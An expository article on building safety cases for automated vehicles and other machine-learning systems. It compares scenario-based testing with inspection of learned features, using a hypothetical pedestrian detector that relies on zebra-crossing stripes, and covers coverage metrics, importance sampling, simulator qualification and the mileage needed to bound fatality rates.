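# Behavioural testing and inspection of learned features in safety cases for automated vehicles and other machine-learning systems

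## What a safety case for a learned driving system has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases, and makers of automated vehicles now write them too. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft rules.

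Neural networks do much of the driving in automated vehicles. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so no engineer writes down the rules it follows. An assessor can gather behavioural evidence by testing the system in simulation or on the road. The assessor can also use feature inspection, which means examining the trained network to find out which patterns in the input drive its output. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI, observes that confidence in self-driving cars currently comes from huge quantities of simulation and road experience. Whether that testing can replace inspection depends on what the safety case has to show.

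### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The requirement that a safety case contain an argument, not just test reports, dates from the 1970s. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, say the argument's purpose is to explain how the design, together with the checks and tests made during development, ensures safety. In the 1990s engineers began to organise the argument around claims.

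A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report or a simulation log, that establishes a fact. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, often by way of smaller claims. (Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give much the same definitions for AI systems in general.) A defeater is a specific doubt which, if true, would break a step of the argument. A fragment of a safety case for a car that drives itself around one town might run as follows, with invented figures:

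- Claim: the car detects people in the road early enough to stop for them.
- Setting: streets in the town with a limit of 50 km/h, by day and by night, in dry weather or light rain.
- Argument: the detector finds people at 40 metres in the test scenes; the test scenes represent the town's streets; the car can stop within 40 metres. If all of this is true, the claim follows.
- Evidence: detection results on 10,000 labelled pedestrians, measurements of stopping distance, and a comparison of the test scenes with traffic surveys.
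- Defeater: nearly all the night scenes show people on marked crossings, and people in the town also cross elsewhere.

The entry for the setting is a small version of an operational design domain (ODD), the industry's term for the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. According to Sidley's summary, the UN draft requires a manufacturer to describe the geographic limits, the types of road and their speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other road users. A claim that the system is safe outside its ODD needs its own evidence.

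Bloomfield and Rushby want every step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true as well. For example, "the detector passed its tests" does not entail "the detector works in the town" without the further claim that the test scenes represent the town. This added claim, which they call a "side claim", needs support too. The standard makes doubts harder to overlook. Some doubt always remains, but the case can stand if its writers have identified the remaining doubts, examined them, and consciously decided to accept them.

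They distinguish two sorts of defeater. An undercutting defeater, such as the shortage of night scenes away from crossings, shows that the evidence is too weak or too loosely connected to the claim to support it. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recording of the car driving towards a person it failed to detect. An undercut claim may still be true, but the assessor has no good reason yet to believe it.

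How much is a piece of evidence worth? Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking whether it discriminates between the claim and its negation, and they cite a measure due to Kemeny and Oppenheim:

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $q$ is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a sound detector would pass a set of night tests on marked crossings with probability 0.98, and a detector with a hidden weakness away from crossings would pass with probability 0.96. The measure is then 0.02/1.94, or about 0.01, so a pass is almost no evidence that the detector works everywhere. If the tests are instead run on unmarked stretches of road, where the sound detector passes with probability 0.95 and the weak one with probability 0.30, the measure rises to 0.52. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against putting numbers into the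 formula in most cases, because they think a rough judgement of low, medium or high gives most of the benefit.

### From separate modules to one network

Engineers have traditionally built driving systems as a chain of modules. Perception turns camera, radar or laser data into a list of objects and their positions. Prediction estimates where those objects will go. Planning chooses a path for the car, and control converts the path into steering and braking. If somebody steps off a kerb, perception outputs a pedestrian four metres to the right of the lane, prediction extends the pedestrian's track into the lane, and planning selects a path that stops short of that track.

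In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) credit this arrangement with giving each module a clear objective and making failures fairly easy for engineers to interpret. But engineers may tune a perception module to a detection score that has little to do with good driving, and the list of objects it passes to the planner may omit something in the original image that the planner could have used.

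An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain of modules with a single learned mapping. Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), in *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation on driver-assistance rules, define it as a large machine-learning model that takes in sensory data and produces an actuation signal. The British company Wayve trains one neural network directly from data to perform all the driving tasks. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that such models are displacing modular pipelines as the industry's dominant strategy.

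The line between modular and end-to-end systems is not sharp. Guan and colleagues point out that many systems called end-to-end still contain recognisable intermediate structure, such as a map of occupied space or a set of tracked objects, which the network learns while learning to plan. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes training its model end to end while also having it output objects and road elements explicitly, so that other software can check them. The perception module of a modular system is usually a trained network itself. Its designers specify what its output is supposed to mean, but that specification does not explain how the network arrives at the output.

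Still, removing the boundaries between modules makes a system harder to assess. Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian. With a modular system, the assessor can tell from the logs whether perception missed the person, prediction got their path wrong, or planning failed to respond to a correct warning. The assessor can also write a separate requirement for each module in advance. ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for malfunctions, takes this approach. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) notes that the standard allocates safety requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can list. A pure end-to-end model outputs only a path or a steering command, so there is no list of objects to check for the missing pedestrian, and no obvious component to which the requirement "detect a person at 40 metres" could apply.

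An explicit intermediate output also allows a test that is impossible without one. Rushby proposes running the driving system in a simulated world and comparing the system's model of its surroundings with that world. The tester can then obscure the lane markings, for example, until the two differ, and so learn how robust the perception is separately from how well the car drives. This is still behavioural evidence, but about a component. The comparison is less informative when an end-to-end network merely displays its detected objects alongside its driving, because, as Guan and colleagues warn, correct intermediate features do not guarantee a safe final action.

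Waymo (2026) writes that pure end-to-end networks risk "black box failures", and it uses a separate onboard system to check every path its driving model proposes. Waymo competes with companies that use end-to-end networks, so its judgement should carry somewhat less weight. Guan and colleagues make a narrower criticism that seems easier to defend. They argue that some learned systems are interpretable, but that failures are hard to localise when developers optimise the whole stack jointly.

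### A detector that has partly learned zebra crossings

A hypothetical company trains a network to detect pedestrians by day and night. Its night recordings come from well-lit main streets, where most people cross at zebra crossings. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors on these recordings. When a body is dim and blurred, white stripes beneath it make "pedestrian" a better guess, so the network learns to use the stripes as well as the shape of the body. The stripes are a shortcut, a learned feature that predicts the right answer in the data but is not what the task is about.

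As a simplified example of where this does harm, suppose the network adds a score for body shape to a score for stripes and reports a pedestrian when the total reaches 0.6.

| Scene | Body shape | Stripes | Total | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day, zebra crossing | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | pedestrian |
| Day, elsewhere | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | pedestrian |
| Night, zebra crossing | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | pedestrian |
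| Night, elsewhere | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | nothing |

Real detectors are far more complicated, and body scores vary from person to person. Somebody in a pale coat might reach 0.6 on shape alone, so the detector still finds some people away from crossings at night, but less reliably. If a test set of 10,000 pedestrians includes only 100 in those conditions, and the detector misses 50 of them but finds everyone else, it scores 99.5 per cent.

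The component is realistic. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for a machine-learning component in a pedestrian emergency-braking system. Shortcuts also occur in whole driving models. Guan and colleagues cite work showing that, on some benchmarks, models can rely heavily on the car's own state instead of perceiving the road. In an end-to-end model, which need not output detections, the zebra-crossing shortcut might never appear as a missed detection, and the car would brake late for some people on some streets.

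### Three meanings of "looking inside"

People who call for inspecting the inside of a driving system can mean quite different activities, and each would reveal something different about the zebra-crossing detector.

Design review examines requirements, architecture, code and the development process. A reviewer of the detector might notice that the requirement, "detect pedestrians in the road", doesn't specify where in the road or under what lighting. The reviewer might also find that the test plan has no night scenes away from crossings. The reviewer can do all of this without inspecting the trained network, and even a flawless review would not show what the network had learned.

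Here an analyst examining the training data would count pedestrians by lighting and location, and find that the night recordings contain few people away from zebra crossings. That is a good reason to suspect that the network has learned a shortcut, but it does not prove it, because a network trained on lopsided data may still learn the shape of a body well enough.

Feature inspection examines a trained network's weights, the numbers set during training, and its activations, the numbers it computes for a particular image. An inspector might find a group of activations that rises whenever stripes are in view, suppress it, and check whether the pedestrian score falls. If it does, the inspector knows that the network uses stripes, but not yet how often this would cause it to miss a pedestrian on a real street. Some writers call this work internal auditing, meaning an audit of the network's internals,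 not one by a company's own audit department.

An assurance case partly published by researchers at the University of Warwick and Wayve shows how much of a safety argument can rest on the other activities. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) divides a vehicle's safety argument by phase of development, then by stage within each phase, then by factors such as people, tools and methods, which yields at least 150 sub-cases. The paper works through parts of the argument for Wayve's single-network system. For the requirements phase, the evidence includes documented requirements and a scoring report on the datasets. For the testing phase, it includes the CVs of the test staff, with a check that each person is suitably qualified and experienced. For the period after deployment, the paper lists methods such as continuous monitoring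 and incident analysis. These parts rely on design review, examination of data and operational monitoring, and none of them calls for a study of learned features. The paper presents only a fraction of the full case, so it doesn't establish that Wayve does no such study.

A single method can also span several of these activities. *UniSTPA* (2025) extends an established hazard analysis technique to the whole life of an end-to-end system, from data preparation through training to the network's internal layers. Applying it to a highway driving function revealed badly designed scenes as well as flaws in the model. However, identifying a hazard in a layer is different from measuring what that layer has learned to respond to. Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction by classifying "mechanistic" evidence separately from "empirical" evidence and expert judgement.

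### The substitution claim

The substitution claim holds that sufficiently broad scenario testing can take the place of feature inspection in a safety case. A scenario, in this context, is a described course of events on the road with parameters that a tester can vary, such as the speed of the car or the distance at which a pedestrian steps out. The claim rests on four premises:

1. Harm depends only on behaviour.
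2. The relevant situations can be listed.
3. Test results carry over to the road.
4. Enough passes establish the failure rate required.

If all four premises are true, an assessor can infer from test results that the car is safe without claiming anything about what the network has learned. Bloomfield and Rushby call such premises side claims, and each needs its own support. A successful challenge to any one of them would undercut the argument, even if the car were safe.

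The first premise is that a network can injure somebody only through what it makes the car do. Two networks that would steer and brake identically in every possible situation are equally safe, even if only one of them uses stripes internally. The second premise is that the people who write the tests will think of the relevant situations. They have to include a pedestrian crossing away from a zebra crossing at night, either as a named scenario or as a combination of parameters that the test programme will reach.

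The third premise holds only if a detector that finds a simulated pedestrian in a dark coat at 40 metres also finds a real one under the same conditions, with a real camera and real rain on the lens. The fourth premise is that a long enough run of passes justifies a numerical limit on how often the system will fail, and that testers can complete a run of that length for harms as rare as a fatal collision. That limit also depends on what counts as one pass, so 10,000 detections on zebra crossings support a different failure rate from 10,000 detections spread across streets in proportion to where people actually cross.

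## How scenario-based testing works and what it covers

A car on ordinary routes seldom meets anything dangerous, so testers learn little about how it handles danger from each kilometre it drives. In scenario-based testing, they stage difficult situations, mostly in simulation. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares this to partition testing of ordinary software, where testers divide the possible inputs into groups and try a few from each. This greatly reduces the number of tests needed if the software handles all the inputs in a group alike. That is a large assumption for a neural network, which can produce quite different outputs for two scenes that a person would group together.

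### From a list of road conditions to a test result

Scenario-based testing starts with the operational design domain (ODD). Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues give the ODD for an automated shuttle trial, Paris2Connect, in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report of the French research project PRISSMA. The shuttle has to follow other vehicles, avoid obstacles, and handle intersections and crosswalks. Its domain excludes parking and work zones. It also excludes roundabouts, because the test track had none.

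Testers then write scenarios at three levels of detail, which Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, call functional, logical and concrete. Applied to a pedestrian, with invented values, they look like this:

| Level | What it contains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | A description in words | A pedestrian crosses in front of the car at night |
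| Logical | A range for each parameter | Car speed 20–50 km/h; pedestrian steps out 15–60 m ahead; walking speed 0.5–2 m/s |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | 40 km/h; 40 m; 1.4 m/s |

Several large research projects adopted scenario-based assessment. One of them, PEGASUS in Germany, focused solely on it, according to *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020).

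Zhong and colleagues use a model that sorts the contents of a scene into five layers to help testers find the parameters. The first layer is the road, including its shape, surface and markings. The second is signs and traffic lights, the third is temporary changes such as roadworks, the fourth is vehicles and people and what they do, and the fifth is weather and light. Zebra stripes belong to the first layer and the pedestrian to the fourth.

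A logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, so testers have to choose which to run. They can pick values at random, spread them evenly over the ranges, or pick them as often as they occur in real traffic. They run most of the resulting scenarios in software alone, some with the car's real hardware connected to the simulator, and a few on a track or a public road.

A recorded drive becomes unrealistic as a test as soon as the car under test does something different from the car that made the recording. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that moves into a gap between two others and leaves too little room. The developers then release a version that keeps a larger distance. In the same scenario the new version stays in its lane, so the test that exposed a fault in the old version no longer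 contains a lane change. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that reusing recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, and that testers must derive new test cases for each new system.

Each test also needs a pass criterion. De Gelder and Op den Camp split a test into a statement to check, the conditions, a metric, and a reference value for an acceptable result. For the pedestrian scenario, the metric could be the distance left when the car stops, with half a metre as "acceptable", one metre as "fair" and two as "good". They assume the manufacturer runs most tests itself and reports only these ratings, because it wants to keep the details secret. An independent assessor repeats some tests physically as a spot check. If the car fails only in low light, the assessor can recommend approval for daytime use. The international standard ISO 34505 (2025) similarly requires every test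 case to include its objective, inputs, steps, platform and expected results.

### Measures of coverage

A coverage figure is the fraction of items on a list that the tests include. The type of item varies. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a review of 26 publications, found that the list most often consisted of the system's requirements. Eight publications used a predefined set of scenarios, and six used situations that the vehicle could face.

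De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, measure how well a collection of recorded scenarios covers an ODD. They sort the recordings into categories $C$, such as "another vehicle cuts in", and give them tags $L$, such as "truck" or "vehicle on the left". If $N(l,c)$ is the number of recordings in category $c$ with tag $l$, and the developer wants at least $n$ of each pair, then

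$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{tag}}(n)=\frac{1}{n\,|L|\,|C|}\sum_{l\in L}\sum_{c\in C}\min\big(n,\,N(l,c)\big)$$

The minimum prevents a surplus of common pairs from making up for a shortage of rare ones. De Gelder and colleagues tried the formula on drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways, with ten categories and 18 tags. Coverage is 100 per cent for $n=10$ but about 97 per cent for $n=100$, because nine of the 180 pairs in their table fall short. For example, only 12 recordings show the car changing lanes ahead of another vehicle while a neighbouring vehicle moves to the right. Developers can use such gaps to decide what to record next.

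They also check whether the categories account for everything in the recordings. With $T$ the set of recorded moments and $M(t)$ the number of scenarios under way at moment $t$, the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario is

$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{time}}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\min\big(1,\,M(t)\big)$$

A similar measure counts road users. If $A$ is the set of road users near the car and $B$ is the set of those who take part in some scenario, the measure equals $|A\cap B|/|A|$. In the motorway data, the ten categories covered about 75 per cent of the moments. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise this to 100 per cent. Replacing all ten with just "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would do the same, as de Gelder and colleagues point out. A score of 100 per cent can therefore result from good categories or from very broad ones.

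For concrete scenarios, the difficulty is the number of combinations. Take ten parameters with five values each. There are $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ combinations, and at one second per simulation they would take 113 days. Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, argue that testing every combination is infeasible, so that everyone involved has to agree on some lesser criterion. A common one in software testing is combinatorial coverage. With $k$ parameters of $v$ values each,

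$$\text{Coverage}_{t\text{-way}}=\frac{\text{combinations of } t \text{ values that occur in some test}}{\binom{k}{t}\,v^{t}}$$

For pairs, $t=2$. The ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 25 pairs of values, so the list has 1,125 items. Each test includes 45 of them, and a well-designed suite of about 50 tests can include them all. Such a suite has 100 per cent pairwise coverage but leaves out 99.9995 per cent of the full combinations.

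Whether that matters depends on the flaw. If one or two values are enough to trigger it, some test in the suite will trigger it. But suppose the car fails to detect people only when they are wearing dark clothes at night on bare asphalt. There are 15,000 combinations of three values, and each test includes 120 of them, so 50 tests include at most 6,000. At least 60 per cent of the combinations are never tested, and the one that triggers the flaw may well be among them.

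### Scenario types that nobody has listed

All these fractions require a complete list of scenario types. Hauer and colleagues ask when a developer may stop looking for new types. They treat each stretch of recorded driving as a draw from an urn and ask how many draws it takes to see every type at least once, which is known as the coupon collector's problem. If there are $M$ equally common types, the expected number of draws is $M(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1M)$, a formula restated in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026). For 45 types, that is only 198 draws.

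Real scenario types are far from equally common, and the rare ones take most of the waiting. Hauer and colleagues therefore add a hypothetical undiscovered type with probability $p_{\text{new}}$ to the known ones and simulate the drawing many times. They look for the number of recordings by which 99 per cent of the simulated collections are complete:

| Probability of the undiscovered type | 15 known types | 45 known types |
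| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 4,608 | 4,594 |
| 0.0001 | 45,930 | 46,561 |
| 0.00001 | 510,755 | 512,982 |

The answer depends mainly on how rare the undiscovered type is and hardly at all on the number of known types, and a much simpler calculation gives almost the same answer. The chance of missing a type in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p_{\text{new}})^n$, which falls to 1 per cent when $n$ is about $4.6/p_{\text{new}}$, or 46,000 draws when $p_{\text{new}}$ is 0.0001.

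A developer with 50,000 recordings and 45 known types could therefore stop if types rarer than one in 10,000 are of no interest. Hauer and colleagues express this as a 99 per cent probability that no unseen type at least that common exists, but 99 per cent is strictly the chance that the developer would have seen such a type if it existed. One in 10,000 is also not very rare. The motorway recordings of de Gelder and colleagues contain roughly five scenarios per kilometre, so at that rate a type just below the threshold would occur about every 2,000 km.

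Three of the four distributions in the study are fictional, including both of those in the table, though the simple formula shows that the main result doesn't depend on them. The assumption of independence is more worrying, because ten cut-ins from one traffic jam are not independent samples. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies the same method to categories that a clustering algorithm found in highway data. This avoids relying on an expert's list, but the number of clusters depends on how the algorithm measures the distance between two scenarios.

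There is also the possibility of many undiscovered types, each very rare. A thousand types with a probability of 0.00001 each would make up 1 per cent of all driving, and 50,000 recordings would miss most of them. The Good-Turing estimate addresses this total. If a developer has $n$ recordings, and $f_1$ is the number of types that occur exactly once among them, the estimated probability that the next recording shows a new type is

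$$\hat{P}_{\text{unseen}}=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why, suppose one recording is removed from the collection at random and treated as if it were new. The chance that its type appears nowhere else in the collection is $f_1/n$. With 25 types seen once among 50,000 recordings, the estimate is 0.0005, or about one recording of a new type in every 2,000. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) notes that this estimate is biased and develops better ones, but the simple version is enough for a rough idea of what is missing.

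The estimate depends heavily on how finely the developer sorts the recordings. If all 45 types in the collection occur hundreds of times, $f_1$ is zero and so is the estimate. If the developer then sorts the same 50,000 recordings more finely, by lighting, clothing and road markings, and finds 400 types that occur only once, the estimate rises to 0.8 per cent. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, observed this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They split 14 kinds of activity into 44 and then 78 states by adding sensor tilt and movement intensity, and the share of activity in thinly sampled states rose each time. With a still finer description, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They prove that merging states can only make the blind spot look smaller. The proof also applies to driving data, although driving data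 may be distributed differently.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

Random draws waste most of the computing time on scenarios the car handles easily. An adversarial search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. The tester picks a measure of danger, often the smallest time to collision, which is the time until two road users would collide if they kept their course and speed. The program runs a batch of scenarios, keeps the most dangerous, changes their parameters slightly and runs them again. Zhong and colleagues review 32 methods for testing driving systems in realistic simulators, many of which use evolutionary algorithms of this kind. Others use reinforcement learning, or a statistical model that predicts which scenario to try next.

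Suppose such a search runs 1,000 scenarios and 400 end in a collision. A better search program would have produced more collisions with the same car, so the 40 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often the car would crash in real situations.

Winkelmann, Kohlhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios*, distinguish three tasks: finding a failure, finding the boundary between safe and unsafe parameter values, and estimating the probability of failure. Only the third requires the likelihood of each concrete scenario. In one of their scenarios, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the automated car, and the parameters are the time gap and the difference in speed. Testers can find by search that the car fails to brake in time when the gap is very small, but they need traffic data to find out how often people cut in that closely.

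Zhao and colleagues make the same point about fixing faults. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal use. Removing many of these faults achieves less than removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. Adversarial search can easily find the 5,000-year faults, since it has no built-in preference for common situations. Zhao and colleagues add that the residual risk is still unknown even after tests reach 100 per cent on some coverage measure.

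Importance sampling makes it possible to concentrate on dangerous scenarios and still estimate a rate. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) describes it as skewing the samples toward safety-critical events and correcting the estimate later. If $p(x)$ is the probability of scenario $x$ in real traffic, and $q(x)$ is the probability with which the tester draws it, the estimate from $n$ tests is

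$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[x_i\text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose that 1 per cent of real crossings happen at night away from a zebra crossing, and that the pedestrian detector that has partly learned zebra crossings misses half of the people there and nobody elsewhere. In 1,000 random tests, the tester would get about ten such scenes and five misses, too few for a reliable estimate. The tester therefore devotes half of the tests to these scenes and sees 250 misses in 500. Each miss is weighted by the scenes' share of real crossings divided by their share of the tests, which is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The estimated miss rate is then 250 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.5 per cent, which is correct, whereas the unweighted rate is 25 per cent.

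The correction needs a trustworthy $p(x)$, which software engineers call the operational profile. If 5 per cent of real crossings took place in those conditions, the same 250 misses would mean a failure rate of 2.5 per cent. A catalogue of scenes does not show how often each condition occurs. *Probabilistically Extended Ontologies* (2024) notes that an ontology, a formal list of what can appear in a scene and how the parts relate, may allow a developer to check whether training data are complete but not whether they are representative. It proposes adding realistic frequencies to the list so that testers can draw from it at random. The correction also needs the probability of drawing each test, which is usually unknown in an adversarial search because the program keeps changing what it draws in response to earlier results. The uncertainty of an estimated rate, expressed as confidence bounds,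 also depends on the number of tests.

### What the description leaves out

Coverage counts items in a human-written description of the scene, but a network that processes camera images computes its output from pixels. The tags that de Gelder and colleagues used on the motorway data record whether a neighbouring vehicle is a car or a truck, its position and speed, and what it is doing. Their recordings are tracks of vehicles seen from above, so they contain nothing about glare or dirty lenses. The tags might be enough for testing a separate planning module, since they describe much the same things as its input. For a detector or an end-to-end driving model, full coverage of the tags leaves most of the input unexamined.

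More tags help only if they are the right ones. Neelofar and Aleti (2022), in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, describe each driving scenario with 61 features, including rain, fog, the time of day, and the type and speed of the nearest obstacle. They project the scenarios onto a two-dimensional map and look for empty regions where testers should add more. They don't measure how much of the program code the tests execute, because training data shape most of the system's logic. This is a good reason, but it also counts against hand-picked features, since none of the 61 records the markings under a pedestrian or the colour of their coat. Many methods vary even less. At least 15 of the 32 that Zhong and colleagues review change only the vehicles and people in the scene, not the road or the weather.

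A test suite can cover every combination of its listed parameters and still miss the flaw. Suppose the company with the zebra-crossing detector tests it in a simulated street, using two kinds of lighting, two kinds of weather, three car speeds and four distances. The testers run all 48 combinations, so coverage is 100 per cent for all combinations, not just for pairs. But the street has a zebra crossing where the simulated pedestrian steps out, and because no one listed it as a parameter, it is there in every test.

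In the simplified scoring model, stripes on the road raise the score of a pedestrian at night from 0.4 to 0.7, above the threshold of 0.6, so the detector passes every test. If someone then adds road markings as a parameter, with the values "stripes" and "none", the number of combinations doubles to 96. The old suite's coverage drops to 50 per cent, although neither the tests nor the car has changed.

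| Lighting | Road markings | Combinations | In the old suite | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day | Stripes | 24 | yes | all pass |
| Night | Stripes | 24 | yes | all pass |
| Day | None | 24 | no | all pass |
| Night | None | 24 | no | all fail |

Once the parameter is on the list, a pairwise suite would find the flaw, because at least one test must combine "night" and "none". Thinking of the parameter is harder. A feature inspector who had noticed that stripes raise the pedestrian score would suggest it at once, but a tester might also get it from an accident report or from knowing how people in the town cross the road. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a procedure for finding triggering conditions, which are circumstances that provoke a hazardous response. Testers look for conditions that the model of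 the scene lacks, add them, and test again.

Testers can also catch a flaw without naming it. If the company had placed its pedestrians at random points in a hundred different streets, some would have crossed bare asphalt at night, and the detector would have missed them. Those failures would have appeared in the results even though the coverage report had no column for road markings. The gap between description and learned feature is therefore mainly a weakness of the coverage figure. It weakens the tests only if they vary nothing beyond what is on the list. This is a reason to test broadly, and it means that a suite with a lower coverage score may be the better one. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) goes further and proposes a definition of corner cases, the rare and difficult situations, that needs no manual specification.

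AI agents can also generate scenarios that a tester might not have listed. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) presents a program that runs on a laptop. A language model receives the requirements and descriptions of the system under test and its surroundings, then writes a scenario as structured text. A separate language model criticises the scenario, and the first one revises it. The program then runs the scenario in a simulator and measures how the system performs. Depending on the scores, it generates either variations on a promising scenario or a new one. Finally, it clusters the results to find conditions in which the system performs poorly, and stores the scenarios and scores as evidence for the safety case. Hodge and colleagues report that this approach finds more edge cases and more hazards than the baseline methods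 they compared it with.

Their scenarios are layouts of obstacles, waypoints and goals for an autonomous machine, so the result may not carry over to city traffic. A format that holds only the positions of obstacles also cannot describe what a pedestrian is wearing, even though a language model has broad knowledge of the world and could well propose a person in a dark coat crossing between two parked vans. The loop does not produce a failure rate, for the same reason as other adversarial searches.

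### Whether simulated results carry over

Varying the right parameter doesn't help if the simulator renders the scene inaccurately. If a simulated pedestrian at night looks sharper than in a real camera image, for example, the body might score 0.65 instead of 0.4. The detector would then find every pedestrian in the 24 dark scenes without stripes, and the company would conclude that the detector has no shortcut, even though it still misses such pedestrians on real streets.

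In October 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international standard for qualifying simulators. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it covers qualification at three levels: how the simulator performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. It applies to open-loop tests, in which the driving system's output has no effect on the scene, and closed-loop tests, in which it does. Manufacturers can use the standard to support an application under the new UN rules, which require them to show that their test environments are credible, but it does not replace those rules.

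The scope excludes both the validation of individual models, such as a sensor model, and any judgement of how well the driving system performs. The first exclusion matters for the detector because an overly sharp night image is the sort of error a camera model would introduce, so someone has to validate the camera model separately. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* likewise treats model validation as a separate task, alongside the tool qualification that ISO 26262 requires for software used in testing safety-critical decisions.

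How much realism a simulator needs depends on the claim. Hodge and colleagues cite work in which even a crude simulation exposed bugs in a robot's navigation, and such findings are valid if testers can reproduce the bugs on the real machine. A claim about the failure rate requires more realism, because errors in the simulator affect the estimated rate. For this purpose, Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called Risk Estimation Fidelity, which concerns whether synthetic and real-world tests lead to matching results about risk. This is more useful than judging whether the images look realistic to a person. For the pedestrian detector, testers could put a dummy in a dark coat on an unmarked stretch of test track at night, build the same scene in the simulator, and compare how often the detector finds the dummy in each.

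## What failure-free testing and driving can prove

The fourth premise of the substitution claim is that passing enough tests shows that a system meets the required failure rate. The number of tests needed depends on how rare the harm has to be, and for road deaths it is very large.

### The bound for zero failures

Let $p$ be the probability of failure in one trial, which may be a scenario, a mile or an hour. If the trials are independent, the probability of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen $n$ passes can reject, at 95 per cent confidence, any value of $p$ that would have produced such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that survives is the solution of

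$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 passes, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that about 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and that there are a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. To show that an automated car has no more than 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, its maker would need about $3/10^{-8}$, or 300 million, miles without one.

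Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a widely cited report from the research organisation RAND, used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. They repeated the calculation for injuries and crashes, and for two more demanding questions:

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100m miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
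| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes a test that a car would pass four times out of five if it really were 20 per cent better. For deaths, the same 100 cars would need to drive for about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

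The 275 million miles are a minimum, because the test allows no deaths. A fleet five times safer than human drivers would average 0.6 deaths over that distance, so it would fail the test 45 per cent of the time. After one death, the fleet needs about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Some deaths will be the fault of other drivers.

The 95 per cent figure means that if the car's death rate were exactly at the limit, only one run in twenty of that length would be free of deaths. It is not the probability that the car is safe, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the driving started.

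### Even odds of the same again

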